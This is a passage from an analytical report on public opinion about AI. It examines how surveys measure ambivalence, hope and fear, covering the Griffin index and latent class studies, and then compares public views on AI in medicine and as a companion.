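| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 19% to 43% | 0% to 24% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 14% to 40% | 0% to 26% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 0% to 31% | 22% to 53% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 0% to 33% | 3% to 36% |

Ipsos writes that excitement and nervousness overlap: "in many cases, it's the same people feeling both emotions". Its percentages prove this for India but not for the United States. The American figures are consistent with two separate groups, one excited and one nervous, but also with every excited person being nervous too and more than a third of the population being neither.

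The minimum overlap is largest where excitement is high. In India it is large because both percentages are high, and a habit of agreeing with statements would raise both, so it doesn't mean that Indians are more torn than Americans. In Japan, the percentages are low enough that at least 22% of people must have agreed with neither statement.

International averages understate how many people must be both excited and nervous. Across all 32 countries, an average of 51% were excited and 50% were nervous, which guarantees an overlap of only 1%. But the minimum overlaps for India, China, Indonesia and South Korea add up to 98 points, or about 3 points per country across all 32. The average overlap must therefore be at least 3%, even if nobody in the other 28 countries felt both emotions.

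In a European Commission survey in spring 2024, 63% of EU citizens agreed that robots and AI are good for society because they help people, and 66% agreed that they steal people's jobs. Because both statements were in the same survey, at least 29% must have agreed with both, and at most 63%.

Neither India's 42% nor the EU's 29% measures ambivalence, because some of these people may have agreed only mildly with each statement.

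### Strong feelings or none

To measure ambivalence, a researcher needs to know how strong each side is. One way is to ask for two separate ratings. *P* is how positive people feel when they think only about the good side of AI, and *N* is how negative they feel when they think only about the bad side. The Griffin index, which the psychologists Thompson, Zanna and Griffin described in 1995, combines the two:

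ambivalence = (*P* + *N*) / 2 − |*P* − *N*|

The first part of the formula is the average strength of the two evaluations. The formula then subtracts the distance between them, because a person who feels much more positive than negative isn't very torn. The table shows four people who rated both sides from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

| Person | Positive | Negative | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|
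| Ambivalent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enthusiastic | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Mostly positive, with serious worries | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

The first two people would both choose the middle of a single scale from negative to positive. They might also both tell Pew Research Center that they are equally concerned and excited. The index separates them, because one scores 4 and the other 1.

The formula can also be written as (3 × the weaker evaluation − the stronger one) / 2, so the weaker evaluation has three times the weight of the stronger. Someone at 4 and 3 scores less than someone at 3 and 3 because one evaluation outweighs the other. Low scores are harder to interpret because the indifferent person scores higher than the enthusiast, although neither is torn. A researcher therefore still needs to look at the two evaluations behind the index.

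Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, tested whether a middling rating can hide ambivalence. For comparison, they needed something that people rate about the same as robots but don't feel torn about, and they chose staplers after a pilot study with 39 people. In the main experiment, 45 people at Bielefeld University in Germany, 42 of them students, rated robots and staplers on two nine-point scales, one from negative to positive and the other from boring to exciting. They then said how conflicted, indecisive and mixed their feelings were, and after that rated the good and bad sides separately.

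| Average | Robots | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| Single scale, from negative (1) to positive (9) | 5.89 | 5.80 |
| Griffin index | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| Mixed feelings, as people reported them (1 to 9) | 5.70 | 2.99 |
| From boring (1) to exciting (9) | 6.24 | 3.53 |

Robots and staplers got similar ratings on the single scale. A real difference could go undetected in a small sample, so Stapels and Eyssel also ran an equivalence test, which showed that the true difference was very probably less than one point. The two differed clearly on the other measures, by about half a standard deviation on the Griffin index and 1.4 standard deviations on the questions about mixed feelings.

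The experiment shows that a single scale can hide ambivalence, but it doesn't show how common ambivalence is. The participants were few and mostly students, and robots were compared with a stapler, which would cause less inner conflict than almost anything people have opinions about. The index can range from −3 to 9 with nine-point ratings, so an average of 4.31 is moderate. Individual scores for robots also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.16, so some participants were probably torn and others hardly at all.

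Being torn can also make people unsure of what they feel. *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* (2025), a study of emotions in general, analysed 1,237 ratings from 311 people. Stronger positive or negative feelings were associated with more certainty, but higher scores on the Griffin index of ambivalence were associated with less. If the same is true of feelings about AI, a person who says "not sure", or who answers differently a few months later, may have strong feelings on both sides rather than none.

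### Sorting people into groups

Latent class analysis groups people who have similar patterns of answers across several questions. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, used it on a Swedish survey. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 took part between June and October 2024, online or on paper. Respondents said whether AI would lead to various outcomes. The researchers used five of these to form the groups: major medical breakthroughs, much better living standards, a major increase in unemployment, a major deterioration of democracy, and superintelligent machines beyond human control.

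The analysis has five steps:

1. The researcher assumes that the population contains a certain number of hidden groups, say three. Each group has a size and, for every question, a probability that a member answers yes.
2. The researcher also assumes that answers are unrelated within a group. The probability that a member gives a particular set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the separate answers.
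3. A computer starts with random guesses for the sizes and probabilities and calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group. It uses the results to improve the guesses, and repeats this until they stop changing. Researchers run the process from many starting points, in case one of them leads to a poor solution.
4. The researcher tries other numbers of groups. Extra groups nearly always improve the fit, so the usual measure for choosing between solutions includes a penalty for complexity.
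5. The researcher looks at the typical answers in each group and gives it a name.

As a formula, the share of the population with a given set of answers is

P(answers) = Σₖ sizeₖ × Πⱼ P(answer to question *j* in group *k*)

where Σ adds up the groups and Π multiplies the answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues settled on three groups. One of their two measures of fit favoured three and the other favoured four. The table shows the percentage in each group who expected four of the outcomes.

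| AI will lead to | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

For the fifth outcome, uncontrollable superintelligence, the figures were 11% among the optimists and 65% among the ambivalents.

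A Swede who expects both medical breakthroughs and mass unemployment has, on those two answers alone, a 71% chance of being an ambivalent and a 28% chance of being an optimist. Optimists who give both answers make up 0.467 × 0.965 × 0.213, or 9.6%, of the population. Ambivalents who give both make up 0.422 × 0.807 × 0.702, or 23.9%, and sceptics who do so make up 0.3%, for a total of 33.8%.

That total is also an estimate of the overlap. Since 82.6% of respondents expected medical breakthroughs and 40.9% expected mass unemployment, between 24% and 41% must have expected both. The estimate of 34% is almost exactly what we would see if the two expectations were unrelated. Swedes who expect mass unemployment are thus about as likely as other Swedes to expect medical breakthroughs. Expectations about living standards and unemployment are slightly opposed, with an overlap of about 15% instead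 of the 16% or 17% that unrelated answers would produce.

By the same method, about 55% of Swedes expected at least one of the two good outcomes and at least one of the three bad ones. This share is larger than the ambivalent group because it includes about 39% of the "optimists".

Fors Connolly and colleagues call the Swedish public polarised, with most people divided between optimism and concern. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, since large majorities of both main groups expect medical breakthroughs. The label "ambivalents" is also questionable. Fewer than a third of this group expect better living standards, so they could be worried people who share one very common hope. The sceptics expect little good or bad from AI, which is closer to indifference than to hostility. Because all the answers were yes or no, the groups don't show how strongly anyone felt.

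#### Two studies of the United States

American researchers have found groups of very different sizes. In 2020, before ChatGPT, Bao, Krause and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,700 adults and grouped them by the risks and benefits they saw in AI (*Whose AI?*, 2022). The group sizes below come from *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026), which cites them for comparison with its own.

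| Group | What its members see in AI | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | More risks than benefits | 33.3% |
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 28.5% |
| Tepid | Slightly more benefits than risks | 24.0% |
| Ambiguous | Moderate risks and benefits | 7.5% |
| Indifferent | Low risks and benefits | 6.6% |

This study comes closest to separating ambivalence from indifference, because Bao and colleagues asked about both the risks and the benefits of AI. They found five groups, including separate ones that rated both high, both moderate and both low. None of the five was purely enthusiastic. The ambivalent outnumbered the indifferent by more than four to one, but nobody knows whether this ratio has changed since chatbots arrived.

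Rafe and colleagues used answers that 5,255 members of Pew Research Center's panel gave in August 2024. Six of their nine questions asked how concerned people were about a particular risk: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, less human connection and job loss. The other three were about excitement or concern in general, trust in AI for important decisions, and regulation. The researchers found four groups:

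- "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) mostly said they were somewhat concerned about each risk.
- "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) mostly said they were very concerned.
- "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%) mostly said they were extremely concerned.
- "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%) gave more varied answers, and for most risks about half of them or more were not too concerned or not at all concerned.

The last group's name is misleading. Its members were the least concerned of the four groups and trusted AI the most, and 44% were more excited than concerned. Rafe and colleagues chose the name because members' answers were spread across the options, which they interpreted as genuine uncertainty. But a spread of answers across the group doesn't show that any one member was torn. None of the six questions about risks had a counterpart about benefits, so an American with great hopes and great fears could easily end up in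 "Extreme Alarm".

Rafe and colleagues also conclude that Americans don't fall along a single line from low to high concern, but their four groups look very much like points along one. Three of the groups correspond to successive answers on the same scale, and the fourth sits mostly below them. Latent class analysis will divide people into groups even when they differ only by degree.

The assumption that answers are unrelated within a group also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues attribute much of this to questions that shared the same answer scale, and regard it as a known feature of such data. The failures may also mean that the groups partly reflect which answer people habitually choose. Rafe and colleagues also had to judge how many groups to use. The measure of fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, but they chose four because the improvements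 were shrinking and, with five, one group would have had only 1.5% of people.

#### Why the mixed group varies from 9% to 69%

The largest mixed group comes from Hong Kong, where Shum and Lau (2024), in *Perils, power and promises*, surveyed 740 smartphone users aged 45 and over in June 2023. They used latent profile analysis, a version of the same method that works with scores instead of separate answers. They classed 18.4% as enthusiasts, 12.3% as sceptics and 69.3% as "indecisive", meaning moderate on the scores for peril, power and promise. Shum and Lau conclude that most middle-aged and older people in Hong Kong are ambivalent. But moderate scores for promise and peril are weak evidence of strong feelings on both sides, and some of this group may have had little opinion.

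*Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance* (2026), a study of psychology students and psychotherapy trainees, distinguishes two kinds of people whom Shum and Lau may have combined. Of the participants, 37.3% gave moderate answers throughout, while only 8.8% were "ambivalent evaluators", who saw AI's potential but worried about risk and over-reliance.

| Study | Name of the mixed group | What puts people in it | Size |
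|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and Lau | Indecisive | Moderate scores on everything | 69.3% |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | Ambivalents | Expecting medical progress and several bad outcomes | 42.2% |
| Bao and colleagues | Ambivalent | Seeing high risks and high benefits | 28.5% |
| Rafe and colleagues | AI Ambivalent | Relatively low concern | 10.6% |
| *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance* | Ambivalent evaluators | Seeing potential but worrying about risks | 8.8% |

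The sizes differ so much mainly because the groups contain different kinds of people. The number of groups also matters, since a study with only three has to put mild, undecided and torn people together. If Bao and colleagues had combined everyone outside their negative group, the result would have been 66.6%, close to the Hong Kong figure. Combining the moderate and ambivalent students would raise 8.8% to 46.1%.

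Real differences between Sweden, Hong Kong and the United States may also affect the results, but these studies can't isolate them. Doing so would require asking the same questions in each place, with separate ratings of good and bad. The best available estimate of how many people in a national population see both a lot of good and a lot of bad in AI is Bao and colleagues' 28.5%, which is six years old.

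### One dimension or two?

Lee's 1963 survey about computers raised the question of whether hope and fear are opposites or two separate dimensions. Psychologists who build questionnaires about AI have returned to this question.

Schepman and Rodway, in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found that positive and negative attitudes towards AI are two separate but partly opposed dimensions. In May 2019, they gave 16 positive and 16 negative statements to 99 British workers from an online panel, then kept the 20 that worked best, 12 positive and eight negative. The two factors had a correlation of 0.59 after the researchers reversed the scores for the negative statements. Hopeful people therefore tended to be less fearful, but one factor accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.59² ≈ 0.35). A test for a single underlying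 dimension gave 0.48 on a measure where 0.85 is the usual minimum, so Schepman and Rodway advise against combining the answers into a single score.

Even when hope and fear are fairly strongly opposed, many people can have both. In the same survey, 86 of the 99 workers agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, and 57 agreed that it is used to spy on people, so at least 44 must have agreed with both. Similarly, 75 agreed that AI threatens job security, so at least 62 must have seen it as both a threat to job security and beneficial in many applications. When most people are both hopeful and fearful, someone can be less fearful than average and still have many fears.

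A newer American scale also measures hope and fear separately. Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, tested 96 statements on 604 adults and kept eight positive and eight negative ones. They used Rasch analysis, which checks whether a set of statements measures one underlying quantity from low to high. They concluded that positive and negative attitudes are distinct rather than opposite ends of one scale.

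Positive and negative attitudes are even more clearly separate when the subject is robots. Stapels and Eyssel cite an earlier questionnaire study of 1,146 Japanese and European participants, in which the two correlated at only 0.21. Among the 1,000 Japanese participants, the correlation was 0.01.

#### The case for a single dimension

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) present the opposing evidence in *Attitudes Towards AI*. They argue that acceptance and fear may just be two ends of the same spectrum, and they designed a 12-statement scale, the ATTARI-12, to measure one general attitude. Half the statements are positive and half negative, and each half covers thoughts, feelings and behaviour equally. The researchers tested the scale on 490 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

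A model with only one factor fitted the answers poorly. Adding a second factor for the negatively worded statements gave a good fit. The general factor then accounted for 79% of the variation the statements shared, and the negative-wording factor for 21%. Stein and colleagues therefore treat the scale as essentially one-dimensional and the second factor as a side effect of wording.

That second factor could equally be a modest amount of real fear. All the negatively worded statements also express a negative view of AI, so the statistics can't show whether people responded to the wording or to the content. To separate the two, a researcher would need four kinds of statement:

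| | Agreeing is favourable to AI | Agreeing is unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| About a benefit | AI will cure diseases | AI won't cure diseases |
| About a harm | AI won't destroy jobs | AI will destroy jobs |

If hope and fear are separate dimensions, answers about benefits should correlate with each other, and so should answers about harms, regardless of the statement's direction. If wording creates the second dimension, answers should group by the statement's direction instead.

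#### How much could wording explain?

As in the surveys about computers, acquiescence can make hope and fear look less opposed than they are. Suppose that they were perfect opposites, and that people's real opinions had a variance of 1. If their readiness to agree had a variance of *v* and was unrelated to their opinions, the correlation between hopeful and fearful answers would be

(−1 + *v*) / (1 + *v*)

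Schepman and Rodway would have found a correlation of −0.59 if they had not reversed the scores. For a perfect opposition to produce that figure, *v* would have to be about 0.26, so people's readiness to agree would have to vary about a quarter as much as their opinions do. That is a lot, but not absurd, so wording could explain much of the second dimension in Schepman and Rodway's results.

The habit of agreeing is a much less likely explanation for the Japanese answers about robots. To produce a correlation of zero, that habit would have to vary as much from person to person as opinions of robots do (*v* = 1). Some of the independence between hope and fear is therefore probably real, at least for robots.

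The content of the statements matters too. The ATTARI-12 measures an overall judgement of AI, and people seldom judge something to be both good and bad overall. They can more easily agree with statements about both particular benefits and particular harms. Germans who judged the risk and benefit of the same scenarios also tended to see the two as opposed, while in Sweden expecting medical breakthroughs was almost unrelated to expecting mass unemployment. Hope and fear seem most opposed when people judge one thing as a whole, and least opposed when they concern different uses of AI.

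### Asking each person for a hope and a fear

The largest attempt to ask the same people about both their hopes and their fears is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of the chatbot. The 80,508 people who took part came from 159 countries. The program asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values. Other versions of Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

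Only about 1% of people described no hope and about 11% expressed no concern, so at least 88% expressed both. The interviewer had asked for one of each, which makes this weaker evidence of mixed feelings than it seems. The concerns also included complaints that have little to do with danger. The most common was that AI is unreliable (27%), and 12% objected that it is too restricted.

The five pairs in which Anthropic matched a benefit with a related harm are more informative. One pair, for example, was learning with AI and losing the ability to think for oneself. People who mentioned the benefit in a pair were more likely than others to mention the harm. The two appeared together 1.6 to 3 times as often as they would by chance, and the average correlation was 0.25.

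The strongest link was between emotional support and emotional dependence. Some 16% of the people interviewed talked about the support, 12% about the dependence, and 22% about at least one, so about 6% talked about both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, that figure would have been about 2% (0.16 × 0.12). About half of those who worried about dependence also valued the support, but most of those who valued the support (about 10 in 16) didn't mention dependence.

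The link was weakest for money, with a correlation of 0.16 between hoping for economic gains from AI and fearing economic displacement. The hopeful and the fearful were more often different people on this topic than on others, though people who hoped for gains were still slightly more likely to fear displacement.

Anthropic concludes that its users tend to hold hope and fear together rather than form separate camps of optimists and pessimists. It acknowledges that asking people about their hopes first, and then about threats to those hopes, may have encouraged them to connect the two. But it argues that this should have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas some links were almost twice as strong as others.

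That reply doesn't address a simpler explanation. People who use AI for emotional support have reason to think about both its comforts and dangers, while a programmer who uses it only to write code may mention neither. This alone would produce a positive correlation, and a stronger one for subjects that concern only some users. Talkative people would also mention more benefits and more harms of every kind. The correlation therefore partly reflects who had the subject on their mind, and it can't be compared directly with the negative correlation from Schepman and Rodway's questionnaire, where everyone had to respond to every statement.

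The interviews are also weak evidence about the general public. Everyone interviewed had a Claude account and enough interest to talk to it about AI, so the sample missed people who fear AI too much to use it and people who don't care about it. Of those interviewed, 67% were positive about AI overall. Anthropic also left out people who didn't answer the question about concerns, which may have removed some of the least worried.

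Anthropic has separately asked 52,000 Americans about their biggest hopes and concerns about AI. It reports broad agreement that people want the promised benefits and fear the disruption, with little division by party, region or education on most questions. Where people disagreed, they mostly differed in how strongly they held a view. The hopeful and the fearful are therefore probably not two political camps. But Republicans and Democrats could give the same average answers even if each party contained a hopeful group and a separate fearful one.

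## What help do people want from AI in medicine and companionship?

Americans are much more willing to accept AI in developing medicines than in matters of love or faith. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. In it, 66% accepted at least a small role for AI in developing new medicines, and 46% accepted one in mental health support. About two-thirds wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to play none in advising people about their faith.

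Medical help is one of the most popular uses people imagine for AI, but fewer support it when asked about their own treatment. People are more divided on AI companionship, and they judge it more harshly for others than for themselves.

### From medical science to one's own doctor

In the Swedish survey, 82.6% of people expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs. People have lower expectations for their own health. In the 2026 AI Monitor, an average of 36% across 32 countries expected AI to improve their health, 42% expected it to stay the same and 12% expected it to get worse. People who answered "the same" may still expect AI to cure diseases, since healthy people may not expect to need those cures.

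Americans are also more optimistic about AI in medicine than about its effect on the country. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by The Next Web, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, and 17% expected the same for the country.

People are less enthusiastic about AI in their own care. In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults how they would feel if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. IT-Online reports that 60% would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. The word "relied" may have lowered support, since it suggests that the doctor hands the work over to AI rather than using it for a second opinion. A poll for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center asked the milder question of whether people were open to AI as part of their care. According to HealthDay (2026), 42% were, down from 52% in 2024.

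Britons are evenly split on a similar question. In a survey by King's College London, 37% supported the use of AI in clinical decision-making and 38% opposed it. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 15% to 8%.

### Eight uses in the United Kingdom

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, published in March 2025, covers eight specific uses of AI rather than a broad term like "clinical decision-making", which could mean anything from flagging a shadow on an X-ray to choosing a drug. The institute, a British research body, designed the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents took part, 62% of those invited from a probability-based panel.

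Respondents said how beneficial each use seemed and, separately, how much it concerned them. They then picked any number of benefits and concerns from lists the researchers had written for that use. Everyone answered every question, so it is possible to calculate the minimum share of people who gave both of any two answers.

The researchers also subtracted each person's level of concern from the level of benefit they saw, so an average above zero means that benefit outweighed concern. The table shows the four uses closest to medicine and companionship.

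| Use of AI | Called it beneficial | Net benefit score | Most common benefit | Most common concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% | +1.34 | Earlier detection, 85% | Doctors relying on it too heavily, 64% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 63% | +0.38 | Automating repetitive tasks, 56% | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking, 66% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | −0.07 | Easier and faster care tasks, 48% | Patients missing out on human contact, 82% |
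| Mental health chatbots | 36% | −0.56 | Faster support, 50% | Isolation through replacing human contact, 68% |

Since 86% of respondents called the cancer scan beneficial and 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily, at least 50% must have done both, and as many as 64% could have. About 91% picked at least one of the scan's listed benefits and about 87% picked at least one of the listed concerns, so roughly three-quarters or more must have picked both.

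But people can tick an item on a list without feeling strongly about it. About 72% picked at least one benefit of mental health chatbots, yet only half as many called the chatbots beneficial. About 90% picked at least one concern, while 63% said the chatbots concerned them. Many of the people who saw both benefits and drawbacks in the cancer scan were therefore probably enthusiastic with a reservation rather than torn.

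The scan's net benefit score was 1.58 in the previous survey, two years earlier. Across the uses that both surveys covered, people mostly saw as much benefit as before but had become more concerned. The Ada Lovelace Institute advises caution in comparing the two surveys, because the earlier one left out Northern Ireland and had a different mix of respondents.

### Why accept the scan but resist a machine doctor?

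#### Accuracy

Doubts about accuracy explain little of the resistance to using AI on scans. In the UK survey, 46% thought AI would predict cancer risk more accurately than a doctor, while 23% thought it would be less accurate, and 64% expected it to reduce human error. A patient can believe AI is more accurate on average and still want a doctor to catch its mistakes.

For mental health, by contrast, only 7% thought a chatbot would suggest treatments more accurately than a professional, while 49% thought it would be less accurate. These low expectations are a plausible reason people resist using AI there.

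#### Who decides

There is better evidence that people want a human to make the final decision. The Germans who rated 71 scenarios welcomed AI that diagnoses disease but not AI that chooses the treatment. Because both ratings come from the same survey, this contrast is more reliable than a comparison of separate polls. In the UK, 63% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, although the question wasn't specifically about medicine.

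The British worry about overreliance goes further because it concerns a doctor who is formally in charge but has stopped using their own judgement. Requiring a doctor to sign off every result wouldn't remove this worry if the doctor signed without looking.

#### Responsibility and explanation

Half of the UK respondents worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible if AI made a mistake in assessing cancer risk, and 41% worried that it would be hard to understand how the AI had reached its conclusion. For automated decisions in general, 62% wanted an explanation every time. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, though people waiting for their own scan results might choose differently.

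#### Being told and having a say

Patients may also resent AI being used in their care without their knowledge. In June 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 72% of US adults thought it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them about any use of AI in their care. Some 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

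While 81% of Americans wanted to know if AI was making a diagnosis, 56% wanted to know even if it was only scheduling an appointment. Much of the demand for openness therefore seems to apply to AI in any role, and it isn't necessarily opposition to medical AI. The 25-point difference is a better guide than the 81% figure to how much the medical decision matters. The share who wanted to know about AI that analyses scans was also 81%, so Americans didn't distinguish here between detecting and deciding.

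#### Lack of experience

Most people have to imagine what AI in their care would be like. Only 16% of the Americans Yam and colleagues surveyed said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. So far, the share of people open to AI in their care has fallen while its use in hospitals and doctors' offices has grown, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to make patients more open to it. They may still become more relaxed once they have seen it work.

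#### Human contact

Some patients may simply want to talk to a person. We can't tell from the UK survey how much this matters for cancer detection, because its list of concerns about scans didn't include human contact. It probably matters less there than elsewhere, since patients seldom meet the specialist who reads their scan. Care robots, by contrast, take over work that brings a carer to the bedside, and 82% of respondents worried that patients would miss out on human contact.

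### Asking a chatbot about one's health

Many people who hesitate to let a doctor rely on AI consult it about their health themselves. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. Even among people who are more concerned than excited about AI, 21% use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited than concerned.

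A few months earlier, Gottfried and colleagues found that only 20% of US adults used chatbots for medical advice. The difference is probably due more to the questions asked than to any growth in use. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of that as medical advice.

Of the people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful. These figures leave out anyone who tried a chatbot, found it useless and gave up. Users were less sure about privacy, with 29% extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

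One reason for this willingness may be that users stay in control, since they can ignore a chatbot's suggestion or take it to a doctor. Most US adults also still seek health information from professionals. In a February 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported by PBS, about eight in ten had done so in the past year, while about three in ten had sought it from AI.

Some people, however, use chatbots instead of seeking professional care. In the survey by King's College London, 21% of those who used AI for health advice had decided against seeing a professional because of something a chatbot said. Among US adults, 22% use chatbots for health because they are cheap or free, nearly two-thirds of everyone who uses them for health. PBS also describes signs that some Americans turn to AI because they struggle to get medical care. People in that position may still prefer a doctor,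 even if they use a chatbot for a diagnosis.

### How many people have an AI companion?

Estimates of how many American adults use AI for companionship range from 1% to 27%, mainly because researchers define companionship differently. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Gizmodo cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov in which 1% of 2,000 adults under 40 said they had an AI companion, and 7% were open to a romantic partnership with AI.

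The highest estimate comes from Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports on 1,000 "AI companion users", whom YouGov recruited from its online panel in May 2026. The term covers people who use chatbots for company when they feel lonely, for romantic chat, for relationship advice or, as Rainie explains, for amusement. By this definition, 27% of American adults who use the internet are companion users, according to the Social Science Research Council.

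Few of these people would necessarily say they have a companion. In the survey, by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and another 15% called the relationship "more complicated". Since 31% of 27% is about 8%, roughly one in twelve American internet users has a chatbot they regard as a friend. Newsday reports that nearly four in ten companion users sometimes talked to AI to feel less alone, or about one in ten internet users. That is close to the 10% who use chatbots for emotional support.

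Teenagers seem more open to AI companions. The Post Millennial describes a survey of American teenagers that Common Sense Media, a non-profit group concerned with children and technology, ran in April and May 2025. About 9% said they used an AI companion as a friend or best friend, and 31% found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. Half said they didn't trust AI companions, so many may enjoy the conversations without believing what they hear.

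Quinn's *Could AI Replace Human Friendship?* reports on a YouGov survey in which only about 14% of UK adults, and 26% of those aged 18 to 34, were familiar with AI companions. Those open to AI companions mainly saw them as useful tools rather than friends.

Mental health chatbots were also unfamiliar to most respondents in the UK survey of eight AI uses. A quarter had heard of them and 7% had used one. The Ada Lovelace Institute equates that 7% with about two million people, but 7% of the UK population figure it cites would be nearly five million, and 7% of adults alone would still be well above two million.

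### Fine for me, bad for other people

Few people who have talked to chatbots think it has harmed them. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 496 Americans. In it, 10% said chatbots had made their own loneliness better, 5% said worse, and 45% said neither. The other 40% had never used one. Gottfried and colleagues likewise found that Americans most often say chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or relationships.

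The balance reverses when the question is about other people. Kikuchi and colleagues asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support.

| Reason for using a chatbot | More help | More hurt | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 18% | 31% |

Twice as many Americans said chatbots had eased their own loneliness as said chatbots had worsened it, but respondents were also twice as likely to think chatbots hurt lonely people as to think they help. British answers show a similar gap. Among those who had used AI for health advice, 53% said it had been good for their own mental health, according to King's College London, while the public as a whole thought by 42% to 31% that chatbots are bad for people's mental health.

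Part of this gap comes from comparing different people. Most people who judge the effect on others have never used a chatbot for support. The question about others also makes people think of someone lonely or depressed, although the typical user is neither. A person who chats with AI for fun could truthfully report no harm and still worry about a depressed teenager who chats with it every night. Users may also be poor judges of their own dependence.

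But lack of experience can't be the whole explanation. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, but 49% of them thought chatbots hurt lonely people and only 23% thought chatbots help.

Kennedy and colleagues found that half of US adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to make them better. Among adults under 30, 58% expected it to make people worse. The question covered all uses of AI, including social media feeds and dating apps, so it doesn't measure disapproval of AI companions alone.

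#### Company for lonely older people

Older people with few visitors are the usual example of people who might benefit from an artificial companion. The German public liked the idea of AI as a conversation partner in elderly care.

Older people themselves may be less keen. Pew Research Center found that only 11% of Americans aged 65 and over thought chatbots help people who use them for loneliness, the lowest share of any age group. Another 32% thought chatbots hurt these users, and 40% weren't sure, which suggests that many older people have no settled view. The question wasn't about older users in particular. Still, younger people's approval is a poor substitute for asking the older people who would live with the machine.

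### Are East Asian publics warmer to AI as a friend?

The idea of AI as a "perfect friend" worried more Britons than it excited, and Cave and colleagues suspected that people in some other countries would welcome it more. South Koreans' enthusiasm for AI products fits that suspicion, but the Japanese are less excited about such products than average. A person can also be excited about a translation app without wanting it as a friend.

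In Pew Research Center's American data, Asian Americans were the only ethnic group more likely to think chatbots help with loneliness (37%) than make it worse (25%). Among white Americans, 16% thought chatbots help and 43% thought they hurt. But the Asian American sample included only English speakers, whose families come from all over Asia, and Asian Americans tend to be more optimistic about AI in general. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what people in Tokyo or Seoul think.

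The evidence that East Asians are warmer toward AI friends than Westerners is therefore weak. A proper test would require asking random samples in Japan, South Korea and several Western countries the same question about AI friends.

### The task, the decision or the human contact?

In the third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, respondents had to choose between two possible applications of AI. The application itself generally influenced their choice more than the risks or benefits that came with it, and detecting cancer was among the favourites.

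But a use of AI can be popular for several reasons. People could like AI that reads scans because it may help save lives, because it usually leaves the decision to a doctor, or because it takes away little human contact.

The Germans liked the idea of AI making a diagnosis but disliked the idea of it deciding on a treatment. Both tasks serve the same medical purpose, and using AI to decide on a treatment need not reduce contact with a doctor, so the likeliest reason is that they wanted a person to make the decision. Robots that lift patients out of bed don't decide on anyone's treatment, but concern about them slightly outweighed the benefit people saw, and by far the most common worry was the loss of human contact.

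The same worry was also the most common one about mental health chatbots, although many people also feared misleading advice (62%) and users not realising that they were talking to a machine (63%). This worry also fits the American results, in which opinion was more negative about chatbots for loneliness, which is a lack of other people, than for stress, which people can relieve alone.

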